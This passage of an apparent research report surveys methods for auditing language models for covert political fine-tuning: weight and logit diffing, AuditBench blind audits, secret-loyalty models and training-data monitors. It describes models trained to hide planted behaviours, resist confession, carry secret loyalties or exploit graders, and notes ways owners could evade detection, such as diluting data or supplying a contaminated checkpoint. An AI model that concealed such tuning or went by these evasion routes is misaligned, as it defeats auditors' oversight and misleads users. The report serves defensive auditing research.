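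The argument from harmless switches is stronger, because it concerns how to interpret an anomaly after the auditor finds it. When Haselhorst and colleagues applied their method to Alibaba's Qwen2.5, prompts on subjects that are politically sensitive in China ranked first among the 518 groups. A similar test on Llama 2, from the American company Meta, showed no such peak. The researchers concluded that the difference probably arose during Qwen's later training, but they did not conclude that anyone had introduced it deliberately.

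So an auditor may find unusual behaviour without knowing the aim, but needs some idea of possible aims to decide whether the behaviour is suspicious. Knowing the aim doesn't guarantee success either, since the defenders in *ToxScreen* knew it and no method found every backdoor.

### What a political auditor could know

In a political audit, knowing the aim would mean knowing who benefits and how the model helps them. The beneficiary may be fairly easy to guess. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, suggests that few actors could give a model a secret loyalty. They might include capable governments and senior employees of AI companies, and auditors could test for loyalty to most of them one at a time. The list should be even shorter for covert political fine-tuning, because the suspect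 is the owner, who may have known donations, business interests or government ties.

Testing a list of possible beneficiaries takes far fewer answers than the token search. Suppose an auditor has the original model and tests 20 parties, leaders and governments, each at the usual 5% threshold. If the tests are independent, a clean model has a 64% chance of triggering at least one false alarm. Dividing the threshold by 20 brings that chance back to about 5%, but detecting a five-point tilt then takes about 3,000 answers per model for each beneficiary, instead of 1,570. With separate prompts for each beneficiary, that is 60,000 answers from each model, compared with 3.6 million in the token search.

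A list can miss people who aren't obvious beneficiaries. An owner might want to discredit a regulator, a local journalist or a small party that takes votes from Harbour. The aim might also be to promote an ideology with no party attached, or a policy that helps the owner's business. A tester could miss the slant in the Musk models by asking only about other business leaders, though a few questions about Musk would expose it.

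The auditor must also guess how the model helps, and be able to recognise that help in an answer. For the Musk models, Hughes and colleagues had another language model judge whether each answer was negative about Musk. That works when most answers are hostile. It would reveal much less about a model that spoke politely of Harbour's leader and her rivals but left out her corruption inquiry, because detecting the omission requires knowing about the inquiry and that a fair answer would have mentioned it.

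## Comparing a suspect model with the model it was tuned from

The auditor can get part of that knowledge from the model that the owner started from. If the original usually mentions the corruption inquiry and the suspect doesn't, the tuning caused the omission, and the auditor can learn this without deciding what a fair answer would contain. Besides answers, the auditor can compare the two models' weights, their activations and the probabilities they assign to words that neither ends up choosing. Researchers call such comparisons model diffing.

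The difference between the two models includes everything the tuning changed, and most of those changes may be harmless. Diffing methods vary mainly in how they pick out the changes worth examining.

### The main directions of the weight change

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, start from ΔW, the change that tuning made to a table of weights. Their method, WeightWatch, uses a standard technique called singular value decomposition to write ΔW as a sum of simple pieces, largest first:

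ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

For each piece, when the input to the table matches the pattern vᵢ, the tuned model adds the direction uᵢ to its activations, with strength σᵢ. WeightWatch keeps the 20 strongest directions from each of two tables in every layer. It then runs ordinary conversations through the tuned model and records how closely the activations line up with each direction. It flags any later conversation that falls outside the recorded range.

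WeightWatch flagged a median of 99.8% of triggered conversations across nine kinds of backdoored model. It also flagged a median of 91.0% of conversations about the forgotten subject across three models that developers had trained to forget one. False alarms on ordinary conversations stayed below 2% in both cases. This is a rare comparison of narrow and broad changes using the same method, but the results varied widely within each group. Scores for the backdoored models ranged from 56% to 100%. The three models trained to forget a subject scored 36%, 91% and 95%, so the second median is the score of one model, which had forgotten Harry Potter.

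How the backdoor was trained also seems to matter. Four of the five models tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, scored 100%. The three kinds tuned by adjusting all the weights scored 56%, 73% and 99%.

A forgotten subject also still acts as a condition, since the model behaves oddly about Harry Potter and normally about cooking. Zhong and Raghunathan removed the forgotten subject from the conversations that set the normal range. An auditor could do the same with Harbour's leader, so the result is fairly encouraging for finding a conditional slant. To find a diffuse tilt, the auditor would have to remove all politics, and the method might then flag political questions in any tuned model whose training data had touched on politics. If the auditor left politics in, the normal range would include the tilt.

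WeightWatch can also help an auditor who has no suspicion yet, by picking out the conversations at the extremes of each range. For Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, some of these concerned Chinese ideology, and Zhong and Raghunathan infer that Qwen's training data included such material. That inference rests on small keyword counts. The Chinese for "Party Central Committee" appeared in five of the about 4,500 conversations picked out for Qwen, and in one each for two American models. The counts for "socialism" were 15 for Qwen and 11 and 10 for the American models. Even a much larger difference would show only that the training covered the subject, not which side the model was trained to favor.

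### Teaching the reference to imitate the suspect

The imitation method from Haselhorst and colleagues removes some of the innocent difference before looking for the rest. They adjust the reference model's weights to minimise

Σₗ ‖hₗ(reference) − hₗ(suspect)‖²,

averaged over ordinary prompts, where hₗ is the list of activations at layer l. The gap that remains on a new prompt is that prompt's score.

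Haselhorst and colleagues say the method does not cover behaviour that lacks a narrow condition, because the reference model would also learn a diffuse tilt. Their prompts come from real chatbot conversations, which presumably include some politics. Nobody has tested how many political prompts it takes to teach the reference model a five-point tilt. An auditor who removed all the political prompts would need to run the same procedure on several clean fine-tunes of the same original model for comparison.

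The results were weakest for political behaviour, which accounted for the three lowest scores among the 12 models tested. Prompts that triggered the slant towards redistribution scored 7.0 standard deviations above harmless ones, compared with 204 for a backdoor about Harry Potter. Politically sensitive Chinese topics scored 5.0 in Qwen and 0.85 in DeepSeek. The DeepSeek score is well within the normal variation between harmless prompts.

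### Traces of the training material in unrelated text

Some tuning changes a model's activations even on text unrelated to what it was tuned on. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 random web texts through tuned models and their originals, and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They translated these averages into words. They also greatly enlarged the averages and added them to the tuned model's activations while it wrote. For a model tuned on risky financial advice, the translation gave words such as "stocks" and "investments". With the enlarged averages added, the same model wrote about high-growth shares when asked for a joke.

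The researchers gave these clues to an AI agent, which could also ask both models five questions. The agent identified the broad subject of the tuning for 91% of 33 models. An agent with 50 questions and no clues did so for 39%.

Minder and colleagues think the mark is a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns cakes, the model can reduce its errors by representing cakes whatever the input. When they replaced that part of the activations with the original model's, the tuned models got worse at predicting their own training data, and two of the three models tested got better at predicting unrelated text.

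This should suit a diffuse tilt, because averaging over many texts preserves a constant change that a probe comparing prompts within one model can't detect. But the mark fades when the training data is varied. Adding one ordinary text for every ten tuning texts weakened it considerably. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged above 2 out of 5, the grade for naming only the core subject. Broad training, the kind that turns a raw model into a chat assistant, left little or no trace. An owner who mixed partisan articles into a large, varied data set would therefore weaken the mark even without meaning to.

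*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method of the same name that works better on mixed data. It compares the two models' logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities for the next token. At each of the first 30 positions in 1,000 general texts, the method lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most, then ranks tokens by how often they appear on these lists. It found more relevant words than Minder and colleagues' method at every mixture tested, up to two parts ordinary text to one part tuning text.

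Kocher and colleagues also tried it on a model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about how AI systems grade answers, and then to hide them. A single pass turned up words connected with at least a third of the beliefs. One was "chocolate", from the belief that graders prefer recipes containing it. But a reader couldn't tell from "chocolate" alone what the model believes about chocolate, or from "Harbour" on such a list whether the training praised the party.

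### Finding the direction of a slant

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) came closer to recovering a direction in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. They rebuilt the slant against Elon Musk from *ToxScreen* in a small Qwen model and ran several diffing methods on it. They scored each method by how high it ranked any of 12 negative judgement words, such as "erratic" and "reckless", among about 72,600 candidates.

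| Method | Best rank, ordinary slant | Best rank after hiding the words |
|---|---|---|
| Weight directions, translated into words | 20 | 1 |
| Diff Mining | 116 | 31,740 |
| Activation differences on web text | 2,126 | 2,864 |

For the last column, the researchers penalised the model during training for making those words more likely on prompts that didn't concern Musk. This almost entirely removed the words from the Diff Mining results but didn't weaken the weight comparison. Other changes can disrupt the weight comparison instead. In a model with a backdoor that made it talk about whales, shuffling the order of the internal units moved the target word from 1st to 101st in the weight comparison's ranking without changing any of the model's answers. Diff Mining still ranked the word first. An auditor with access to the weights should therefore use both kinds of comparison.

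Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control model on the same questions about Musk but with neutral answers, and no method ranked the negative words highly for it. This suggests the comparison can distinguish a slant from coverage of a subject. However, they chose the 12 words by comparing the slanted model's answers with the control's, and a real auditor wouldn't have that list. A fifth of the training examples were slanted, and the model's answers about Musk were always negative. The researchers warn that if the slanted share were small, the strongest weight directions would mostly reflect the legitimate training.

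A further method looks for what the tuned model has learned to detect. It ranked "musk" first for the slanted model, but also ranked the subject highly for the neutral control. The result would still give a political auditor a name to ask about.

### Magnifying a small change

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (ICML 2026) uses two methods to try to make a hidden change more obvious. Rank truncation keeps only the largest singular component of each weight difference, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ. Adversarial decoding amplifies the difference between the two models' logits during generation, so that words the tuned model would rarely produce begin to appear. The paper tests the methods on AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with hidden behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

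Rank truncation did much better than earlier methods on models trained with synthetic documents, but hardly beat the baseline on models trained with example conversations. Adversarial decoding performed as well as rank truncation. If political tuning follows the same pattern, rank truncation will be less likely to catch an owner who uses example conversations than one who uses synthetic documents. It may also fail when the tuning data is mixed, because the largest weight change may have nothing to do with politics.

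Exaggerating the change that tuning made could make a small tilt detectable from fewer answers. Suppose a model chooses between a wording that favours Harbour and one that doesn't, and tuning raised the favourable choice from 50% to 55%. On the logarithmic scale that logits use, this is a change of 0.20. Multiplying it by ten raises the favourable choice to 88%, which a few dozen answers would reveal. But an accidental shift from 50% to 51% would also grow, to 60%, so exaggeration doesn't help separate deliberate changes from accidental ones.

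*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to magnify a model's existing tendency by training for it. The researchers tune the suspect model and a control model on blatant examples of a behaviour, but let only a small share of the trainable weights change. Under this restriction, a model that already has the tendency should learn the behaviour more fully than the control. The method distinguished seven AuditBench models from the model they were tuned from, including one that opposes AI regulation. For that model, the researchers used 200 examples on a related theme, the rapid deployment of powerful AI.

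An auditor could train the suspect model and the model it was tuned from on openly pro-Harbour answers and see which learns them more easily. The auditor would first have to guess whom the covert tuning favours. The tilt might also be too slight for this test to detect, since Kane and colleagues chose the seven models partly because they showed their hidden behaviours clearly.

### Comparing answers alone

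An auditor without access to weights or logits can ask a language model to read pairs of answers from the two models and describe how they differ. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) did this with 1,000 real user prompts, grouped the differences into hypotheses, and tested these on 500 new prompts. This method worked about as well as a more elaborate one based on sparse autoencoders.

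Both methods detected that a model tuned on risky financial advice had become harmful, though the harmful-advice hypothesis applied to only 3.4% of prompts. Both failed to detect the assumption in a model trained to assume that its user is a woman. They instead detected shorter and sometimes broken answers, which were real side effects of the tuning. Kempf and colleagues later found that the model had never stated its assumption in answer to their prompts.

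Political prompts would make a political tilt more likely to show, but this test could still miss a five-point tilt. Suppose the two models' answers are independent and the judge can tell which ones favour Harbour. Exactly one of the two answers would favour the party on about 250 of 500 prompts, and it would be the suspect's in about 55% of those cases. The margin of error at 95% confidence is about six points either way, so that result could easily be chance. A targeted count with the sample sizes worked out earlier would settle whether the tilt is real, while an open-ended search for differences would probably turn up changes in length and formatting.

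### When the auditor also has the training data

In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave an AI agent the original model, the tuned model and the training data, and asked it to decide whether a customer of a fine-tuning service had tampered with the model's safeguards. They ran 20 audits on each of eight attacks and five harmless fine-tunes. With all its tools, the agent detected 56.2% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate.

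That figure is fragile because only 100 audits were of harmless models, so a 1% false-alarm rate allows just one false alarm. With none allowed, detection fell to 6.2%.

When the agent could only question the two models, it caught 1.4% of attacks and had an AUROC of 0.56, close to guessing. When it could only read training examples, it caught 23.1% and had an AUROC of 0.85. Many of the attacks stay hidden unless the user knows a cipher, a trigger or a particular instruction, but the training data contains clues to them. A diffuse tilt isn't hidden this way, so questioning should work better on it if the agent asks thousands of questions instead of a handful.

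Reading the data might also show how the tilt got there, but partisan material can be hard to recognise one piece at a time. An article praising Harbour's fishing policy looks ordinary on its own. The auditor would need to count how many articles favour each party and compare the balance with that of the source they came from. Even that can fail, because data can pass on a preference without mentioning it. One of the models that Minder and colleagues studied acquired a preference for cats from training only on number sequences produced by another model with that preference.

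### A worked example

Suppose the owner friendly with the Harbour Party tunes a public model on 20,000 conversations about local services. In 2,000 of them, the answer is slightly more favourable to Harbour than to its rivals, and the resulting tilt is five points. Nobody has run this experiment, so the table gives each method's likely output, judging from the results above.

| Method | Likely output | What the auditor must still work out |
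|---|---|---|
| WeightWatch | Conversations about buses and permits, perhaps some about elections | Whether the training on elections favoured anyone |
| Imitation on ordinary text | Nothing, if the text includes politics; otherwise high scores for political prompts | Whether clean fine-tunes score as highly |
| Activation differences on web text | Words about local services | Whether politics was absent or too diluted to show |
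| Diff Mining | The same words, with "Harbour" possibly lower down | Whether the training praised, criticised or just mentioned the party |
| Adversarial decoding | Openly pro-Harbour wording | How much of the lean is accidental |
| Language model reading pairs of answers | "Shorter answers with more local detail" | Whether there is a political difference too small to notice |
| Reading the training data | The 2,000 conversations, if the auditor recognises the pattern | Who chose them, and why |

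Several of these outputs would look much the same if the owner had tuned the model on an honest archive of a town where Harbour runs the council. The party's name would come up often, and the answers might describe its policies more warmly because residents did.

The original model may not be neutral. If it favoured Harbour in 45% of answers and the tuned model does so in 50%, the five-point shift could be a correction. Comparing the two models measures the change, but the auditor needs a separate standard of fairness to judge whether it made the model better or worse.

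### Who has the original?

If the owner tuned a public model and says which one, anyone can download the original for comparison. This is common. Zhong and Raghunathan counted more than 3,000 fine-tunes of one version of Llama 2 on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2025. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service holds the original model, the tuned model and the customer's data, so it could check a political client's model in a way that no outsider could.

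The comparison is much harder when a developer tunes its own private checkpoint, a saved version of the model from partway through training. The nearest public relative may be a raw model that hasn't yet learned to hold a conversation. Differences between that model and the suspect reflect everything the developer did, including the political tuning. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (Haller, Vamvas and colleagues, 2025) used political questions to compare raw models with versions trained to follow instructions, and found that this ordinary training can change the direction of a model's bias.

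The earlier formula for judging a model on its own also applies to comparisons with an imperfect reference, if the spread among clean models is replaced by u, the standard deviation of the political shift that innocent training causes between the reference and the finished model. For a five-point tilt, the best possible AUROC is 0.96 if u is two points and 0.76 if u is five points. The second figure is the same as with no reference at all when clean models differ by five points. An imperfect reference is therefore useful only if u is smaller than the spread among clean models. An auditor could estimate u from developers who publish both versions of their models, though a secretive developer's training may not resemble theirs.

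Some methods work even when the reference is not the model that the suspect was tuned directly from. When Minder and colleagues used the raw model as the reference instead of the chat model they had tuned, their agent identified the training subject about as well as before. They tested this on five sets of false facts in two models, all with narrow training data. Haselhorst and colleagues also succeeded with references that shared only a common ancestor with the suspect, but they have no formal way to separate tampering from the normal differences between two independently trained assistants. Comparing weights requires two models with the same structure, and Diff Mining requires both models to divide text into the same tokens.

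An auditor can also try to work without the original model. Zhong and Raghunathan applied WeightWatch directly to a model's weights, which worked perfectly on some models and hardly better than chance on others. Adversarial decoding can use a reference prompted to behave safely. A political version might use one prompted to be neutral, but the difference would show how far a model departs from its own attempt at neutrality, and a clean model may depart from it as well. Kane and colleagues' method could compare how readily copies of the suspect model learn to favour Harbour and a rival party, but this too would measure the model's political lean regardless of what caused it.

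A regulator or a large customer might be able to force the developer to hand over the checkpoint, but the developer could supply one saved after the political training had begun. Both models would then share much of the political tilt, so the comparison would make the suspect model look free of political tuning. Developers could guard against this by depositing a digital fingerprint of each checkpoint with an outside body during training. The fingerprint would prove that a checkpoint existed on a certain date, but the auditor would still have to find out what it had been trained on by then.

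## Blind audits of models given a hidden political preference

An auditor who can't obtain a trustworthy original has to investigate the suspect model largely from scratch. Researchers test this approach with blind audits, in which one team implants a behaviour in a model and another tries to discover it without knowing what it is. In the best-known example, from 2025, Marks and co-authors trained a model to do whatever it predicted the automated grader in its training would reward, even when it recognised the reward as a mistake. Three of the four teams of human auditors discovered this goal, but the fourth, which had neither the weights nor the training data, did not.

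One failure is weak evidence about what auditors can achieve by chat alone. But Sheshadri and colleagues cite another auditing game where chat access was not enough to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

People can't play an auditing game again once they know the answer, so later researchers replaced the human teams with AI agents. The agent in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* could chat with the model, analyse data and use interpretability tools, and it won the 2025 game 42% of the time. That game had one hidden goal, which was unrelated to politics. Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench, a collection of models that covers 14 hidden behaviours. Two of these are political: a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and scepticism about regulating AI.

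### How AuditBench works

All 56 models in the main set started as the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.3 and play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Sheshadri and colleagues trained four models for each behaviour, one for each combination of two ways of implanting it and two ways of training the model not to confess.

Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations, 3,000 that showed it and 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned it from 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which researchers had noticed PRISM-4 behaving that way. Learning from descriptions of themselves made these models much more likely to confess. In a March 2026 post, Sheshadri and colleagues report that before any training against confession, the document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and the conversation-trained ones on about 9%.

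To make the models less likely to confess, the researchers collected conversations in which a model had confessed and rewrote its answers to remove the confession. They then either trained the model on the rewritten answers or used a stronger method, KTO, which also penalised the original confessions and cut the confession rate to 1% or 2%.

While checking 11,060 audit transcripts for anything they hadn't planted, the researchers found that about a fifth contained an answer in which the model went on to write the user's next message. Almost all of these came from KTO models, and the cause was a mistake in the training data. The researchers corrected the mistake, retrained the affected models and reran every experiment. The success rates below come from the corrected version. This is also a warning for auditors, since an accident in training can be easier to notice than the behaviour somebody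 meant to plant.

The auditor is a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instructed to find the planted behaviour. It can give the target model instructions, ask it questions and hold long conversations with it. After writing 25,000 tokens, it must submit ten guesses, and it succeeds if another language model judges any of them correct. The researchers ran the auditor 16 times on each target model in each of 13 set-ups, one with chat alone and 12 that each added a different tool.

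With the four prompting tools, the agent can write the opening words of the target's answer (prefilling), have the target write a user's message instead of its own, or have it continue plain text outside any conversation. It can also read transcripts from Petri, a program that puts models through staged scenarios. Five tools read or alter the target's activations. They include sparse autoencoders, two kinds of steering, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. The last three tools are "scaffolded" versions of the first three prompting tools, in which a helper model writes up to 100 varied inputs at a time.

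### How often the agent succeeded

With chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The three basic prompting tools made almost no difference, but their scaffolded versions raised the success rate to 58.0% for text continuation, 53.2% for user messages and 51.6% for prefilling. One reason the basic tools helped so little is that the agent often didn't use them. In two-thirds of the runs that offered basic text continuation, the agent never tried it.

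Some tools lowered the success rate. It fell to 30.9% when agents had the Petri transcripts, partly because they used their questions to pursue ideas from the transcripts, such as self-preservation. A political auditor who relies on a general-purpose safety test could make the same mistake.

How the researchers had trained the target affected the agent's success about as much as which tool the agent had. Averaged over the set-ups, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on document-trained models with the gentler training against confession, and 22.2% of the time on conversation-trained models with KTO. On this second group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

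A model with covert political tuning would probably resemble the conversation-trained models more than the document-trained ones. An owner who wants a model to favour Harbour would train it on favourable answers or articles, and has no reason to add documents saying that the model is biased. With scaffolded text continuation, the agent found the behaviour in 86.6% of runs on the document-trained models with the gentler training, probably because those models had learned from plain text. A model tuned on partisan articles might also produce similar articles when asked to continue plain text, but they would be about Harbour's policies, and the agent would still have to infer the bias.

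Newer tools have done better. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that an improved method of steering models towards honesty raised success on document-trained models from 42–44% to 83–91%. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes add-ons that get a model to state behaviours it has learned, and reports that they outperformed every other tool on AuditBench. The 58% figure is therefore out of date as a limit on what auditors can do. But the steering result covers only the easier half of the benchmark, and a model can state that it has a political lean only if it represents that lean internally.

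Detection also depends on the behaviour itself. Chat alone reliably exposed the models that flatter users, promote themselves or try to form emotional bonds, because they do so in ordinary answers. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, had a language model check ordinary chat answers from some of the AuditBench models. More than 80% of the flattering model's answers showed its behaviour, compared with about 0.01% for a model that gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. A diffuse political tilt is always active, like flattery, but is harder to recognise in a single answer.

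### The model that is sceptical of AI regulation

In the first political behaviour, the model expresses doubts about regulating AI when a conversation turns to specific AI laws. An AI company might want this slant, which depends on a topic instead of a trigger string.

Sheshadri and colleagues describe what happened with the document-trained version that had the gentler training against confession.

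| Set-up | Successful runs out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 1 |
| Sparse autoencoders | 8 |
| Activation oracles | 14 |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 15 |
| Scaffolded text continuation | 15 |

These differences are too large to be due to chance. The March post reports a similar contrast from an earlier run, with 0% for chat alone and 88% for activation oracles.

The sparse-autoencoder tool ran 50 general questions through the model and listed the features that became active. Some concerned AI governance, regulation and criticism of government. With that lead, the agent asked ordinary questions about AI policy until the model's answers showed a bias against regulation of AI in particular. An auditor who began with a list of political topics, including AI laws, might have found the bias without any special tool.

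The table may overstate how well the tools would work on a new political slant. Sheshadri and colleagues developed the tools using 12 models covering six behaviours, including both political ones, and the regulation model in the table was one of the 12. They used these models to choose settings such as steering strength and how strictly to filter the sparse-autoencoder features. The effect may be small, because they chose the settings based on how often a tool's output contained clues across all 12 models, not on how often the agent succeeded on the regulation model.

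The model that praises Anthropic researchers is a cleaner test because it was not in the development set. It also resembles a model with a political slant that depends on who the user is. Chat alone rarely exposed the behavior, and none of the tools that use activations helped. But when the agent used the scaffolded tool to have the target write users' messages, it wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then tried such users and found that the target responded to them differently. The agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the conversation-trained one, both of which had the gentler training against confession.

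If an owner had tuned a model to be more agreeable to Harbour councillors, the same tool might produce simulated users who introduce themselves as councillors. The tool gets the model to reproduce the kind of conversation it was trained on, much like the recitation step in Microsoft's scanner. It would be less useful for finding a bias that is the same for every user.

### The model that favours Russia

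Of the behaviours in AuditBench, the preference for Russia most resembles covert political fine-tuning because it benefits a government, has no trigger string, and can affect answers to ordinary questions about foreign policy. There is less evidence about how easily auditors can find it than there is for the regulation model. In their March post, Sheshadri and colleagues list it among the behaviours that chat alone often fails to bring out, which leaves the agent with nothing to identify.

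An outside check suggests that a model may show its hidden preference only weakly, even when the auditor knows what to look for. Before testing their own method, Kane and colleagues screened smaller versions of 13 AuditBench models, built from Alibaba's Qwen3-14B. To pass the criteria they set in advance, a model had to show its behaviour more than half the time on prompts meant to bring it out, and the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its lead over the original Qwen model had to exceed 20 percentage points. Seven models passed, including the one that opposes AI regulation, but the one that favours Russia failed.

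A model could fail this screen and still have the preference, because the screen required a large shift. A model that favoured Harbour in 55% of answers, up from 50%, would fail no matter how many answers the researchers collected. Sheshadri and colleagues found that every planted behaviour was stronger in the larger Llama models than in the untrained original. The two checks used different base models, prompts and judges, so the preference for Russia may be stronger in Llama.

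Screens like this can still give a misleading picture of auditing. Researchers need test models that clearly have the behaviour, so they discard models that show it only faintly, which are the ones a cautious owner would create. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that their models may be easier to audit than models in which a behaviour emerges more diffusely, because they planted each behaviour through narrow, explicit training.

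The audit format is also poorly suited to measuring a small preference. If the agent wrote only 50-token questions, its 25,000 tokens would cover 500 of them. Detecting the five-point Harbour tilt takes about 1,570 answers from the suspect model and as many from the original model, which the agent doesn't have. The scaffolded tools could collect 1,570 answers in 16 large batches, but they cut each answer off after 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, so it would be hard to judge whether an answer had omitted something. The agent would also have to count favourable answers, whereas in these audits it mostly looks for something odd. Model diffing avoids some of these problems, but only for auditors who have the original model.

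### Whether the auditor would clear a clean model

Every target in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, and the agent is told to find one. The agent's success rate therefore measures how well it can identify a behaviour that certainly exists. An auditor of a commercial model must first decide whether the model has a planted behaviour at all, and one correct guess out of ten can't support an accusation of political tampering.

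In a blind audit by Prasanna and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read a few randomly chosen answers from a model and either described the model's hidden behaviour or concluded that it had none. The option to find nothing matters because models under pressure can invent secrets, which an auditor may mistake for real ones.

When Prasanna and colleagues pressed a Llama model with no planted behaviour to name its goal, it often said it was maximising users' engagement or promoting its fictional developer. A judge counted 9% of its answers as confessions to forming emotional bonds with users and 6.5% as confessions to self-promotion, both of which are AuditBench behaviours. In AuditBench, models steered towards honesty also admitted to faults they didn't have, and agents given the steering tool succeeded in only 22.3% of runs.

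A model pressed to say which party it secretly favors may name one just because it was asked to. Before treating the answer as evidence, the auditor should ask other models the same question, or the original model without the fine-tuning if possible.

In their main experiment, Prasanna and colleagues got more informative confessions by training a fresh copy of Llama to imitate a secretive model's answers to everyday prompts. The copy learned about the hidden behaviour more readily than it learned to conceal it. Under the most direct prompt, the copies' confession rate peaked at 65%, compared with 22% for the models they imitated. From three answers, the blind auditor could identify at least the topic of the hidden behaviour in 78% of draws, up from 38%.

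The researchers used only document-trained models, because these seem to have learned what their behaviour is. The gains were much smaller for models with the stronger KTO training and when the copy was built from a different base model. A model that its owner tuned on partisan examples might have a political lean without having learned anything about the lean that it could report. The copy could still inherit the lean, but the auditor would then have two biased models and still need a neutral one.

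### A loyalty that depends on the user

Lamerton and Roger tested what happens when the auditor already knows part of the answer. Their three main models, of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, each have a narrow secret loyalty to one real politician, whom they don't name. When a user with extreme views wants to take drastic action that would help this politician, the model encourages it. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of test conversations of this kind, and in at most one of 100 similar conversations about other politicians.

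The researchers defined five levels of knowledge and wrote prompts for each. They used five techniques, including direct questions, prefilled answers and letting the model write both sides of the conversation. The table combines answers from all three models and all five techniques, with 450 answers at each level.

| Level | What the auditor knows | Answers that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|---|
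| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0 |
| 2 | Models can also have secret loyalties | 0 |
| 3 | Level 2, plus what kind of user activates the loyalty | 0 |
| 4 | Level 2, plus the politician's name | 21 (5%) |
| 5 | All of the above | 52 (12%) |

Knowing the name therefore helped more than knowing the activating condition, but even with both, most answers revealed nothing. The best single result at level 4 was 17%, from questioning the 7-billion-parameter model directly. Untrained versions of the same models produced no confirmed detections at any level.

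Lamerton and Roger told their automated judge to count an answer only if it named the politician, the type of user and the encouragement of extreme action. An answer that only hinted at warmth towards the politician counted as a miss, though a political auditor would want to follow it up. They set this strict standard because models often invent loyalties when an auditor suggests that they have one. Even so, when they checked the 106 answers that the judge had flagged across all their models, they rejected 35.

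They also ran 20 Petri audits of each model at each level. At levels 1 to 4, the trained models' Petri scores were about the same as the untrained models'. At level 5, the researchers read the transcripts and found the loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of audits of the main trained models. But they found similar behaviour in 70% of audits of the smallest untrained model, presumably because it was too willing to go along with extreme requests, whomever they benefited.

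An auditor can test whether a model is loyal to one politician or just generally compliant by substituting other politicians in the prompts. Lamerton and Roger did this with the 7-billion-parameter model at level 5, using the five prompting techniques. Loyalty was revealed in 18% of answers for the real beneficiary and 4% to 8% for each of four other politicians. With only 50 answers per politician, the confidence intervals overlap, but Petri's scores showed the same pattern on three of its four measures. When Petri was given only the politician's name, substituting other politicians made no clear difference.

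An auditor without this knowledge could test every combination of politician and condition. Twenty politicians and 50 possible conditions make 1,000 combinations, so testing each one 20 times would take 20,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger think searching even a moderately broad list would be too expensive, and suggest starting with the most likely combinations.

The slant about Harbour's leader would be easier to find than this loyalty. It appears whenever a user asks about her, so an auditor who guesses her name knows both the beneficiary and the trigger, which makes level 4 equivalent to level 5. But the slant is also much milder, and Lamerton and Roger's judge would never have flagged an answer for leaving out a corruption inquiry.

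There are two other reasons not to treat the near-zero results as a general limit on chat-based audits. The loyalty appeared less reliably in Petri's conversations than in the researchers' own test conversations, so some audits failed because the model behaved normally, not because it concealed anything. The samples were also small, with 150 answers for each model at each level. Zero detections in 150 answers is compatible with a true rate of about 2%, so an auditor who sent thousands of suitable prompts might see a few revealing answers, but would still have to recognise them.

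### Looking for planted examples in the training data

Lamerton and Roger had better results when they examined the training data. They made three more models whose data contained smaller shares of planted conversations, and gave Claude Haiku 4.5 100 random conversations from each data set. They told it to rate how concerning each conversation was as training data, from 1 to 5, without mentioning politics or loyalty.

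| Planted share of the data | Conversations rated 5 | Of those, planted |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

By contrast, the prompting techniques revealed the loyalty in at most 3% of answers from each of these models, even when the auditor knew the politician's name. A single planted conversation is also better evidence than a suspicious answer, because it can show both the beneficiary and the behaviour.

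The monitor gave its top rating to only about a third to a half of the planted conversations, assuming the three random samples of 100 contained about 12, six and three of them, as expected. It also gave that rating to two ordinary conversations in each sample. If these rates held when only one conversation in 1,000 was planted, the monitor would flag about 50 ordinary conversations for every planted one it flagged. The counts are too small for a precise estimate, but someone would clearly have to read the flagged conversations.

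The planted conversations were also alarming on their own, because many encouraged political violence. A monitor with the same instructions would not flag slightly partisan text, and some training data can change a model's behaviour even though it looks entirely harmless.

To detect political tuning, a monitor could instead count how many conversations favour each party. In the earlier example, 2,000 of the 20,000 conversations about local services slightly favour Harbour. If the rest favour no party, a random sample of 100 would contain about ten that favour Harbour and none that favour a rival. If the data were even-handed, a split of ten to nil in either direction would happen by chance about once in 500 samples. The auditor could therefore detect the imbalance with far fewer conversations than the number of answers needed to measure the resulting tilt.

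This depends on the monitor recognising slight favouritism and not being biased itself. Even a developer who agrees to share the data could leave out the partisan part, so the auditor would also need some proof that the data set is complete.

### Subtle preferences without a trigger string

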